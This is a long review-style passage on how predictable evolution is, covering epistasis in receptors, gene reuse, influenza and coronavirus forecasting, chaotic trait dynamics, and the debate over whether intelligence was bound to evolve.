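For mutations with a half-life of 10%, the old measurements still account for 71% of the variation in effects once 5% of the protein has changed. The human protein differs from the first steroid receptor by 42%, and over that distance the figure drops to about 5%. For mutations with a half-life of 100%, the figure over the same distance would still be 75%.

The measured half-lives ranged from 3% to practically infinite:

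| Half-life | Share of mutations | Variation in the human protein that effects in the first steroid receptor account for |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | About a quarter | 10% |
| 50% to 200% | 20% | 68% |
| Above 200% | 54% | 98% |

The bottom row makes prediction look easier than it is. About 35% of all the mutations destroyed the protein in every version, so a forecaster can rule them out but can't use them to predict what will evolve. Among the changes that happened as the steroid receptors evolved, 43% had short or medium half-lives, and many of those were possible only for a limited time. Of the short-lived mutations that the first steroid receptor could have tolerated, 90% became too harmful in at least one of its descendants. Fossils and modern genomes contain no trace of these lost opportunities, so a history based on the changes that did occur will understate how much depended on chance.

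The steady rate still helps in predicting the effect of a particular mutation. The rate at which a mutation's effect had changed in seven stretches of the protein's history was a good guide to the rate in the eighth. A forecaster can therefore estimate how unreliable an old measurement has become, but not in which direction it is wrong. This requires repeating the experiment in several versions of the protein. Rates estimated from two versions agreed poorly with those from all nine, but five versions gave fairly good estimates. *Epistasis and evolution* describes similar work on coronavirus spike proteins, where the problem affects forecasts of new variants.

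Thornton interprets the results as evidence against the idea that selection has perfected our genes. In the University of Chicago's *Genetic predictability steadily erodes during evolution, new study shows*, he describes present-day genes as the product of "random but consequential chance events". That is a fair description of the sequences, but all the ancestral proteins bound to the same DNA target, so selection preserved this function while the effects of possible mutations drifted. The experiment also covers one small part of one family of proteins, and these effects may drift faster or more slowly in other proteins.

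An enzyme can regain a lost function without returning to its old sequence. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an enzyme that researchers had evolved away from its original activity and then selected to regain it. The enzyme did so through a mixture of reversed and new mutations. When the researchers allowed only new mutations, the activity improved 70-fold in five rounds and then stalled short of the original level. Epistasis can open evolutionary routes as well as close them. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* that it helped this same kind of receptor evolve new functions.

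### The same genes in different species

If a mutation's effects change as lineages diverge, distant relatives should be less likely than close ones to use the same gene when they evolve the same trait. Conte, Arnegard and colleagues tested this on wild plants and animals in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* (2012). They searched a database for studies of repeated evolution, found 1,612 papers and kept the 25 that met their criteria. For each pair of populations, they added up the overlap in each gene's contribution to the trait. Suppose gene A explains 70% of a colour change in one population and gene B explains 30%, while genes A and C explain half each in a second population. The overlap is then 50%, all of it from gene A.

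The average overlap was 32% in studies that crossed the evolved population with its ancestral type and searched the whole genome, and 55% in studies that tested a gene the researchers already suspected. The lower figure is more trustworthy because testing one gene can miss all the others that contribute. Even 32% is high, since the average overlap would be 5% if 20 genes could each produce the trait and every population used one at random.

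Gene reuse fell from about 80% for populations that had separated recently to between 10% and 40% for the most distant pairs. We would expect this decline from epistatic drift, but it also has another cause. Close relatives often inherit the same useful variants from their common ancestor, so selection can act on them without a new mutation. *Repeated genetic adaptation under demographic limits in kiwifruit* compared two species and attributed nearly 90% of their shared adaptive genes to variants that already existed in the ancestor, and only 2.4% to separate new mutations. Reuse of inherited variants gives no reason to expect adaptation to involve the same genes in a lineage with a different ancestor.

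*Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* (Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia, 2025) adds that most of the evidence comes from traits controlled by one or a few genes with large effects. When many genes each have a small effect, different combinations can produce the same result, so gene reuse should be lower. Conte's averages are therefore probably too high for a trait like body size.

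Collections of famous cases overstate gene reuse even more. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that 111 genes accounted for 611 of the 1,008 cases in a catalogue of genes that biologists had linked to evolved differences. But researchers tend to look first at genes that others have already found, and the catalogue leaves out searches that found nothing. Early claims about whole genomes were also overstated. According to Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, early studies reported widespread molecular convergence among echolocating mammals and among marine mammals, but later ones found little more than chance would produce.

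### Springs full of poison

Relatedness does not always determine how much lineages converge. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) covers ten lineages of small fish, spanning 40 million years of evolution, that independently moved into springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, which is lethal to most animals. For each of the 45 pairs of lineages, the researchers counted the genes whose activity in the gills had shifted in the same way. The count ranged from 0 to 412, and the pair with 412 belonged to different genera.

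Pairs of lineages from springs with similar water and climate had more shifts in common, but closely related pairs did not. With only ten lineages, a modest effect of relatedness could have gone undetected. Relatedness might also matter less here than usual, because hydrogen sulfide blocks a process by which nearly all animals get energy, and nearly all animals have the same ancient cellular machinery for breaking down the sulfide. The fish had to increase the activity of machinery they already had. Tobler and colleagues suggest that ancestry might have a stronger influence in other tissues, which are less directly exposed to the poison.

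Some apparent historical accidents may therefore be responses to conditions nobody measured. A biologist who classified the springs only as poisonous or harmless would have attributed the differences between the fish to chance.

Yeast gives a more controlled view of how the environment matters. Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, measured about 4,000 mutants that had adapted to low glucose. They used three main environments, one of them salty, and about 20 slight variations on each. They then modelled the fitness of genotype $g$ in environment $E$ as

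$$X(g,E) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \phi_k(g)\,\beta_k(E)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the mutation's effect on the cell's $k$th hidden property, $\beta_k$ is how much that property matters in the environment, and $D$ is the number of properties. A few properties were enough to predict fitness well, both near the conditions where the mutants had evolved and far from them. But the properties that mattered in one main environment only partly overlapped with those that mattered in another. A little added alcohol helped one mutant in the salty broth, harmed it in another main environment and barely affected it in the third.

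Ghosh and colleagues think that only a few functions limit a cell's growth at any time, and that a new environment changes which functions those are. If so, a forecaster can predict the fitness of thousands of mutants from a manageable number of measurements, but must measure again when conditions change substantially.

### From fitness down to mutations

Sticklebacks show how repetition fades as the comparison becomes more detailed. In many lakes these fish have lost their pelvic spines. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 such populations:

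| Level | How many of the 13 populations were alike |
|---|---|
| Trait | All 13 had a reduced pelvis |
| Gene | 9 had lost DNA that switches on the gene *Pitx1* in the pelvis |
| Mutation | None of the 9 had lost exactly the same stretch |

The researchers chose these populations for their reduced pelvises, so the top row does not show how often the trait evolves. The lower rows are informative because the researchers did not choose the fish for their genes.

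Other animals have also evolved similar traits despite genetic differences. *Parallelism in eco-morphology and gene expression despite variable evolutionary and genomic backgrounds* found similar body forms and gene activity in separate populations of a northern fish, but few shared regions of the genome. Three of the sulfide-spring species live in the same spring and have very similar gene activity but little similarity in their DNA. *Distinct Genes with Similar Functions Underlie Convergent Evolution in Myotis Bat Ecomorphs* reports that bats evolved similar ways of life through different genes that do similar jobs.

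Fitness is the most predictable of these levels, as the trimethoprim landscape showed. Many mutations can disable or strengthen a gene, several genes can often alter a trait in the same way, and more than one set of traits can make an organism successful. Selection acts on that success, however the organism achieves it. A forecast can therefore be reliable at one level but useless at the level below.

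The pattern does not hold when very few mutations will work. Seven insect species evolved resistance to organophosphate insecticides through the same single amino acid change in the same gene. Conte and colleagues note that pufferfish and several snakes evolved resistance to the nerve poison tetrodotoxin through changes at a few positions in the proteins it binds. In these cases, as with HIV and the drug 3TC, a poison acts on one specific site, and the target has to change there and still work. Someone who knows the site can predict the mutation even in distantly related species.

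Complex traits may be an exception for a different reason. Jiang and colleagues simulated lineages that evolved a new organ by adjusting the activity of 50 regulatory genes. Lineages that had to match only a few properties evolved different patterns of gene activity, but those that had to match nearly as many properties as there were genes evolved similar patterns, even from different starting points. Extra requirements leave fewer patterns that work. If the activities of two genes only have to add up to 10, for example, 6 and 4 will do, and so will 3 and 7, but if the first must also exceed the second by 2, only 6 and 4 will do. This could help explain why animals as different as flies and mice use the same regulatory genes to build their eyes.

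But the model gave every lineage the same 50 genes and at first fixed what each gene did. When Jiang and colleagues let the genes' effects evolve too, the patterns stayed more varied. Flies and mice could use the same genes because both inherited them from their common ancestor.

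## Forecasting evolution and scoring the forecasts, 2014 to 2026

Epistasis explains why knowledge of a mutation's effect goes out of date. Scored forecasts show how far ahead biologists can predict in practice. In a fair test, the forecast uses only information that existed before the outcome. Researchers can publish a forecast and wait, or make one for a past date and compare it with later data kept out of the model (held-out data). They also need a rival forecast for comparison, usually that nothing will change, because even a poor forecast can look accurate when little happens.

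### Projecting next year's influenza

Influenza has the longest record of forecasts. Vaccine makers need six to eight months to produce a vaccine in eggs, so the World Health Organization (WHO) has to choose the vaccine strains about 12 months before the next season's peak, as Huddleston and Bedford (2025) explain in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*. In that time H3N2, the fastest-evolving seasonal type, acquires three or four amino acid changes in haemagglutinin, the surface protein that antibodies mainly attack.

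In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that predicts which virus strains will become more common. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote, describes a newer version and shows how the original fits into it. The forecaster first builds a family tree from virus sequences, divides it into clades (groups of strains with a recent common ancestor) and measures each clade's share of current infections.

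The next step is to estimate each clade's fitness. People who have had one strain are partly immune to similar ones, so the 2014 model counts how many amino acids differ between a clade and each earlier strain at the epitopes, the sites where antibodies bind. The fewer the differences, the more immunity the clade will meet. The model also counts recent changes outside the epitopes and treats each as slightly harmful. The fitness of clade $i$ is then

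$$F_i = -a\sum_k r_k c_{ik} - b\,m_i$$

where $r_k$ is the weight of past strain $k$ in people's immunity, $c_{ik}$ is how well immunity to $k$ protects against $i$, $m_i$ is the number of changes outside the epitopes, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If fitness stays constant over the forecast, the clade's share after time $t$ is

$$x_i(t) = \frac{x_i(0)\,e^{F_i t}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{F_j t}}$$

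Suppose three clades have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their yearly fitness values are 0, 0.5 and 1.5 on a scale where only the differences matter. A year later, their shares will be 39%, 32% and 29%. If the least fit clade had started at 50% and the fittest at 20%, the middle clade would have fallen from 30% to 26%. Forecasting a clade's share therefore requires information about its competitors as well as the clade itself.

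When Łuksza and Lässig tested the model on past H3N2 seasons, it correctly predicted growth for 93% of the clades that grew and decline for 76% of those that declined, according to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*. The chance that a forecast of growth is right also depends on the share of clades that grow. At these rates, it is 79% if half of all clades grow, but about 50% if only a fifth do.

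It is also unclear how much of this success came from the biology in the model. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* describes a method that uses no knowledge of epitopes, only how densely the tree branches around each strain, since a fit strain should leave many descendants quickly. The method identified ancestors of the next season's viruses about as well as the 2014 model did, and the two methods' predictions were very similar from year to year.

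### Hindsight in the choice of sites

In 2020, Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues compared these ideas with a no-change forecast in *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*. They developed their models on viruses from 1990 to 2015 and then tested them on held-out viruses from 2015 to 2019. The score is the average number of amino acids by which the predicted virus population differed from the real one a year later, so lower is better:

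| Forecast based on | Development years | Held-out years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.40 | 6.82 |
| Epitope changes and harmful mutations | 6.89 | 6.46 |
| Tree branching and harmful mutations | 5.44 | 7.70 |
| Antibody tests and harmful mutations | 5.82 | 5.97 |
| Epitope sites chosen with hindsight | 5.71 | 8.06 |
| Best possible mix of existing strains | 2.60 | 2.28 |

The model that did best in the development years did worse than the no-change forecast in the later held-out period. The held-out period is the fairer test, although it has only eight test dates, so one unusual season could have a large effect.

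The fifth row shows how hindsight can enter a forecast unnoticed. Łuksza and Lässig took their list of epitope sites from a survey of beneficial mutations between 1968 and 2005. In the new test, a model based on those sites beat the no-change forecast at the first three dates, until the forecast for April 2006. Over all the development years, it did so at only seven of 23 dates. In the held-out years it was slightly better than no change, averaging 6.70 against 6.82. Huddleston and colleagues suspected that the list had worked partly by "borrowing from the future". To check, they made a new list of 25 sites where mutations had spread rapidly up to 2015. Forecasts based on the new list were good for those years but poor for the next four.

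In both periods, forecasts based on laboratory measurements of every single-amino-acid change in one 2009 strain did worse than assuming no change. The measurements were most useful when that strain's clade was first emerging, as we would expect from epistatic drift. The antibody tests probably held up better because laboratories kept testing new strains, so the model could use recent measurements.

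### Mutations on the rise

*Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues, 2021) examined 120 mutations that had spread from nothing to 30% of H3N2 viruses in the years since 2000. The mutations were selected because they had risen to that level, and on average they then stopped rising. Sixty days later, a mutation was about as likely to be below 30% as above it. A mutation with a steady advantage would almost certainly have gone on to take over.

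Past growth was an equally poor predictor of whether a mutation would eventually spread to the whole population. The chance of that was close to the mutation's current frequency, as expected under drift alone, when every copy has equal prospects. Dense branching in the tree did not improve the forecast, nor did three of four published lists of epitope sites. Mutations that had arisen more than once did slightly better than others.

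H3N2 still evolves under selection, since its surface proteins change much faster than they would by drift alone. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues suggest that a mutation's benefit may be short-lived, because competing strains catch up or because the mutation evades the immunity of only some people. Strong competition alone is probably not the explanation, because in their simulations of viruses under selection, fitter mutations had visibly better prospects even when many beneficial mutations were competing.

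The H1N1 virus that has circulated since 2009 was somewhat more predictable, and mutations that were becoming more common tended to keep spreading. This may be because the virus was so new that people had more similar immunity to it. We cannot assume that a forecasting rule for one lineage will work for another, even within one species of virus.

Although growth is hard to predict, the earlier methods could still pick good vaccine strains because a typical strain is never very far from whichever relative succeeds. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues built an artificial sequence from the most common amino acid at each position, without estimating fitness. It was slightly closer to future viruses than the strain with the densest branching, and the two were identical in 19 of 48 periods.

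The result is an average over many genetic backgrounds, so it does not rule out useful forecasts for particular clades. The antibody-based model's score on held-out data suggests that some such forecasts are possible, although the model beat the no-change forecast by less than one amino acid.

### How errors grow from three months to twelve

Huddleston and Bedford measured how influenza forecasts worsen with distance, using H3N2 viruses from 2005 to 2019. They also varied the delay between taking a sample and publishing its sequence, which averaged about three months before the COVID-19 pandemic. For clades that already made up at least 10% of the viruses, the average error in the forecast share was, in percentage points:

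| Months ahead | No delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| 12 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

Faster sequencing improves three-month forecasts but makes almost no difference at twelve months. Even with the usual delay, a six-month forecast had a smaller average error than a twelve-month forecast with no delay. This favors vaccines that manufacturers can produce faster, such as those based on mRNA. But some errors were much larger than the average, reaching 78 points in either direction at twelve months. The forecasts also used tree branching and harmful mutations, a combination that had done worse than assuming no change in the held-out years, so a better model might have smaller errors.

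Machine-learning models use more information for the same task. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* describes one called VaxSeer, which ranks vaccine strains by combining predictions of how common each circulating virus will become and how well the vaccine will match it. Its developers, Shi and colleagues, reported in 2025 that its H3N2 choices scored better than the WHO's in nine of ten past seasons, and its H1N1 choices scored at least as well in six. The scores were based on later virus frequencies and laboratory tests of antibody match, so they do not show that VaxSeer's choices would have prevented more illness.

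In *FluEvoFormer*, Agarwal, Yogarayan and Sayeed (2026) add a second surface protein, neuraminidase, and information about protein structure. They also test their model on artificial variants designed to resemble future ones. Such tests can expose weaknesses, but unlike tests on real seasons, they depend on the designers' assumptions about what a future variant looks like.

### Coronavirus variants a month ahead

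Forecasts for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, have been more accurate over shorter periods. In *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) reconstructed the data available in eight countries on the 1st and 15th of each month in 2022 and forecast the main variants' shares 30 days later. Their simplest model has the same form as the influenza projection, but it estimates each variant's growth rate from its recent growth, without using any biology.

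Across countries, the median error was between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The mean error was much higher, between 5.8 and 12 points, because a few forecasts were far off. In the United States the mean error was 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 for a forecast that repeated the latest known shares. The models' uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. In the countries with the most sequencing, ranges that should have contained the true share 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

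Recent growth was a good predictor here but a poor one for H3N2 mutations. One likely reason is that these forecasts looked only a month ahead, which left little time for an advantage to disappear. The new variants of 2022 also replaced older ones very quickly, so their advantages were large enough to detect despite the noise. The study does not show that the same growth rates would predict the dominant variant a year later.

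### Stripes and colours in a stick insect

Predictability can also differ between two traits of one animal. *Timema cristinae* is a wingless Californian stick insect that uses camouflage against birds. Some individuals are plain green, some are green with a white stripe along the back, and some are dark. In 2018 Patrik Nosil and colleagues analysed 25 years of field data. Their predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in how the frequency of the stripe changed over time, but only 14% of the variation in how colour frequencies changed.

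The stripe was more predictable because selection favours whichever pattern is rarer, perhaps because birds learn to look for the common one. If striped insects become unusually common one year, their share tends to fall the next, so this year's frequency is a good guide to the direction of next year's change. Colour depends on several opposing kinds of selection and on weather that varies from year to year, so forecasting it also requires forecasting the weather.

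Sampling error could produce some of the same pattern. If researchers happen to catch too many striped insects one year, their next sample will probably contain fewer, even if the population has not changed. So the field experiments matter because they tested directly whether rarity is an advantage. In 2024 Nosil and colleagues also reported similar ups and downs in the stripe's frequency in all ten populations they had followed for at least a decade.

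The forecasts work because both patterns already exist and selection keeps returning the population towards a balance between them. The 2024 study also traced the origin of new camouflage forms to several large rearrangements of the genome. Which rearrangements occur, and when, depends on mutation, so a reliable forecast of next year's stripes is little help in predicting what new forms the species will have in the distant future.

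### Beetles in the heat and proteins in a computer

In *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025) tested the expectation that strong selection makes evolution more predictable at every level. They used beetles from California, Brazil and Yemen that had lived in the laboratory at 29 °C for about 200 generations. The researchers then kept two lines from each population at 23 °C and two at 35 °C, and compared how seven traits and the genome changed.

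They treated each line's evolution as an arrow in a space with one dimension per trait and measured the angles between arrows. An angle of 0° means that two lines changed in the same direction, and 90° means that their changes were unrelated. The average angle was 39° in the hot lines and 67° in the cold ones, so the traits did evolve more repeatably in the heat. But the genes evolved more repeatably in the cold, where 296 genes had signs of selection in all six lines, compared with 51 in the heat. Both counts are far above what chance would produce.

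As a result, a forecaster could use genetic data to predict how well a hot line had adapted only if the data came from beetles of the same original population. Rêgo and colleagues think that many combinations of genes can produce heat tolerance, and that epistasis matters more in the heat. There were only two lines per population at each temperature, so the exact angles are uncertain. Still, a conservation biologist using DNA to predict which wild populations will survive warming would need to calibrate the method separately for each population.

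Ferreiro, González-Vázquez and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between levels in *Forecasting protein evolution by integrating birth-death population models*. Their program starts with one protein and simulates its descendants. In one version, a variant's fitness is the probability that it folds correctly,

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta G/kT}}$$

where $\Delta G$ is the free energy of folding, which is more negative for a more stable protein, and $kT$ is the scale of thermal energy. A variant with a fitness of 0.9 is nine times as likely to leave two descendants at the next event as to die out. The program then adds mutations to each descendant, calculates its stability and repeats the process.

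The team compared the results with proteins from HIV, SARS-CoV-2 and influenza. The forecasts of stability had acceptable errors, but the forecasts of sequences were less accurate. Stability is easier to forecast because many sequences are about equally stable and selection removes the less stable ones. The SARS-CoV-2 test used an artificial target, which combined every change found in 384 genomes of the Omicron variant and so may not match any virus that existed.

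### What more data can fix

The virus studies let us separate some of the errors that more data would reduce from those that it would not. Estimates of a new coronavirus variant's growth rate change sharply in the variant's first one to three weeks, when few sequences exist, and then stabilize. Earlier and more even sampling would reduce this error. Influenza forecasters also lack up-to-date data on people's immunity, which Kikawa, Huddleston and colleagues (2026) set out to provide in *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus*.

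But extra data can quickly stop helping. Abousamra and colleagues found that collecting more than about 1,000 sequences a week did not improve a country's 30-day forecasts, and that 200 were nearly enough. In 2022 the United States collected about 2 million sequences and South Africa about 16,000, yet their mean errors were 6.3 and 7.0 points.

Sequencing more viruses cannot reveal mutations that have not happened yet. The bottom row of the earlier influenza table shows roughly how much error these mutations cause. A forecaster who knew exactly which existing strains would succeed would still have been off by 2.28 amino acids in the held-out years, because new mutations arose during the year. The no-change forecast was off by 6.82, so a perfect choice among existing strains could have removed 4.54 of that error. The antibody-based model removed 0.85, about a fifth of what was possible.

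Some of the error comes from the models themselves, so the remaining four fifths are not necessarily due to missing data. When Huddleston and Bedford replaced their model's fitness estimates with ideal ones calculated from the outcome, faster sequencing did improve twelve-month forecasts, by about 0.27 amino acids. A strain's success also depends on who infects whom, which nobody can measure beforehand.

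Meijers and colleagues think the emergence of new variants limits existing forecasts to about a year. They expect the exact genetic changes to remain difficult to forecast, but think that data on immunity can indicate which antibodies the next successful variants will evade.

### Chaos without chance

Evolution could be unpredictable even if there were no random mutations or drift. In a chaotic system, fixed rules determine everything that happens, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. In 2014 Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov showed that evolution can behave this way when many traits affect how individuals compete. They modelled the change in each trait $x_i$ as

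$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j b_{ij}x_j + \sum_{j,k} a_{ijk}x_jx_k - x_i^3$$

The sums describe how the direction of selection on one trait depends on the values of the others, and the last term prevents any trait from becoming too extreme. Doebeli and Ispolatov chose the coefficients $a$ and $b$ at random and ran the model many times. A system of this kind with one or two traits can only settle to a steady state or cycle, but chaos was very common when many traits interacted. Each change in one trait alters selection on the others, and their changes then alter selection on the first, so the population keeps evolving even in a constant physical environment.

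A short calculation shows why better measurements help less here than elsewhere. Suppose an error in a trait doubles every 10 generations, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 20% of the trait's range. If the initial error is 1%, it has to grow 20-fold, which takes $10 \times \log_2 20$, or 43 generations. Compare this with an ordinary contest between two types, in which a forecaster misjudges the steady yearly or per-generation advantage by one percentage point. If the forecast is a 50% share, the true share will be 60% after about 41 generations. The forecasts last for about the same time at first, but they respond very differently to better data:

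| Initial measurement | Steady selection | Chaos |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 41 generations | 43 generations |
| 10 times as accurate | 405 generations | 76 generations |
| 100 times as accurate | 4,055 generations | 110 generations |

Each tenfold improvement makes the forecast last ten times as long under steady selection, but adds only 33 generations under chaos. More data can therefore extend a forecast under chaos, but the amount needed rises rapidly as the forecast gets longer.

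Doebeli and Ispolatov used random coefficients instead of measurements from real organisms, so their model shows that chaos is possible but not how common it is in nature. In 2017 they found that evolution in such models tends to become more stable as the community fills with competing species. A year later Artur Rego-Costa, Florence Débarre and Luis-Miguel Chevin added an environment that changes in a regular cycle. Large environmental changes made chaos less likely and evolution easier to predict, because the population had to follow the environment. Even when evolution is chaotic, the population's traits stay within limits, so a biologist may be able to predict the range of forms that will evolve, even for generations too far ahead to predict the exact form.

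## Whether intelligence was bound to evolve, 1964 to 2026

Since the 1960s, biologists and astronomers have argued about whether life on a planet like the early Earth will, over billions of years, produce anything as intelligent as a human being. The answer matters for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly consists of listening for radio signals from other stars and can succeed only if such intelligence evolves often enough.

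### Simpson's humanoids

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made the best-known case against the view that intelligence was bound to evolve in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", a 1964 article in *Science*. He split the question into four probabilities. He thought the chance that suitable planets exist was fair, and the chance that life arises on them much lower but appreciable. The chance that this life evolves in a predictable way was exceedingly small, and the chance that it leads to humanoids was almost negligible. Conway Morris (2003), in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, notes that Simpson still expected many planets to have life because the universe is so large. Simpson's pessimism came from contingency, since our species is the product of a particular history that no other planet will have had.

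However, Simpson used the word "humanoid" in two senses. He defined it as an organism with intelligence comparable to ours, which could have a different anatomy. But he then argued that humanoids would appear only where history had matched the Earth's in all essentials, which is a condition for duplicating human beings. Another species that can do mathematics may be quite likely to evolve even if it is practically impossible for *Homo sapiens* to evolve twice.

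According to *SETI in vivo* (2017), Gould accepted in 1985 that evolution could produce intelligence elsewhere, but was unsure what form it would take. Conway Morris went much further in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, which includes a chapter on Simpson. He expected convergence to produce something like us once life was established on a suitable planet, but thought such planets might be very rare. He and Simpson could therefore both expect SETI to fail, even though they disagreed about whether evolution was likely to produce something like us.

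### One species in 50 billion

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr and Sagan, an astronomer and leading supporter of SETI, agreed that life probably exists elsewhere but disagreed about how likely it is to evolve intelligence. Mayr argued that high intelligence rarely evolves. Animals branched into 60 to 80 phyla, of which only the chordates led to high intelligence, and among the roughly 24 orders of mammals only the primates did. By his rough estimate, as many as 50 billion species have existed and only one built a civilization, whereas eyes evolved dozens of times.

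Mayr suggested two explanations. Selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of species do well without it, or high intelligence may be extraordinarily hard to acquire. Brains use a great deal of energy. He also cited a suggestion that our ancestors had to give up living in trees before their brains could grow so large, because mothers needed their arms to carry helpless babies.

Mayr's figure applies to each species, however, while the forecast is about planets. If each species has an independent chance of one in 50 billion, a planet with 50 billion species has a 63% chance of at least one success. Sagan made the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that if we can generalise from the Earth at all, we should conclude that a planet with enormous numbers of species produces a technological one well within its star's lifetime. If we can't generalise from the Earth, we can't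 use Mayr's one in 50 billion either.

Sagan also rejected Simpson's stricter sense of "humanoid", because SETI needs only creatures that can build radio telescopes. He argued that there may be many routes to such creatures, each unlikely, but with a substantial total probability. His claim that it is generally better to be smart than stupid was less convincing. Mayr replied that if this were true, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart, and they had not. Sagan answered that we are descended from single-celled organisms, but this shows only that some lineages became smarter.

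### Passive and driven trends

Sagan saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Other supporters of SETI have pointed out that brain size has grown roughly exponentially or as a power of time, according to *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial* (2018). In *Full House* (1996), Gould explained how such a trend can arise even if selection doesn't favour the trait.

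Gould compared the evolution of complexity to a drunk who staggers at random along a pavement, with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The wall stops him, so sooner or later he falls into the gutter, though he never aims for it. Life began close to the lowest possible complexity. Lineages could not become much simpler than bacteria, but some could become more complex, so the maximum rose while bacteria remained the most common form of life. Biologists call this a passive trend. If the trend were driven, increases in complexity would be more likely than decreases even far from the minimum, or more complex lineages would multiply faster. Simpson had come close to Gould's view in 1949. According to *Life In The Universe*, he concluded that the only universal trend in evolution is life's tendency to expand.

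Suppose each lineage has a complexity score that starts at zero and goes up or down by one point at each step with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only go up. After 100 steps the average score is 8, and 6% of lineages score 20 or more. After 400 steps the average is 16, and 34% score 20 or more. The average rises even though nothing favours complexity, and the most common scores are still near zero.

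In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea described three ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart:

- **The minimum.** If the simplest members of a group become more complex along with the rest, the trend is probably driven. In a passive trend the minimum stays near the wall.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** Well away from the wall, increases should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, but should be about equally common if it is passive.
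- **Subgroups.** A passive trend makes the whole group's distribution lopsided only because of the wall, so a subgroup far from the wall should not be lopsided in the same way. In a driven trend it should be.

McShea had already applied the second test to mammal backbones. He measured complexity by how much the vertebrae differed from one another, and found no general bias towards greater complexity.

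Body size in marine animals gave a different result. In *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), Noel Heim and colleagues compiled the sizes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. Average volume rose 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell less than tenfold. The minimum test alone would suggest a passive trend, but random change from a small starting size could not explain such a large rise in the average. Most of the rise occurred because classes of larger animals diversified more than classes of smaller ones, so the rise is not evidence that selection usually made individual lineages larger.

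A rise in maximum brain size cannot settle the question, because either kind of trend would produce it. In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) examined the fossil trends and concluded that humanlike intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. He called the belief that it is the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the story in which chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans learn to talk, farm and shoot.

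Even under a passive trend, the chance that at least one lineage will have a very large brain would grow over time. The wait may be long, because a random walk takes four times as long to get twice as far. A driven trend would also give some reason to expect larger brains in a particular lineage.

### Why every observer finds intelligence

The evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence for either side. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) illustrates why with two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in $10^{1000}$. Either way, every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because otherwise it would not be there to look. The paper asks whether our evolution shows that engineers can build an equally intelligent machine, but this observation selection effect applies just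 as much to forecasts about other planets.

Researchers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible, and among a million planets with life, one predicts 1,000 civilizations and the other predicts one. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who might have existed. If all civilizations are the same size, you would then favour the first theory by 1,000 to 1 before examining any fossils. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist, and your existence doesn't change the even odds. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find the first result objectionable because it depends so little on evidence. Anyone who rejects it has to look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

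Other lineages provide some evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve. We were bound to find intelligence in our own lineage, but we could have existed even if crows and octopuses were stupid. If a lineage had only one chance in a million of evolving a crow's intelligence, we would almost certainly not find it in several other lineages.

Studying the side branches only partly avoids the bias, because they share ancestors with us. In his slides, Shulman lists three interpretations of the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from something like a flatworm. Or the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee may evolve easily, while the step from there to human-level intelligence is very improbable. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually adaptable nervous system, in which case the improbable event happened before the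 branches separated and benefited them all.

### How birds and mammals built their brains

To choose between these interpretations, we need to know how much the clever animals inherited from their common ancestors. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals reason with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, including a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, yet ravens plan ahead and crows use tools.

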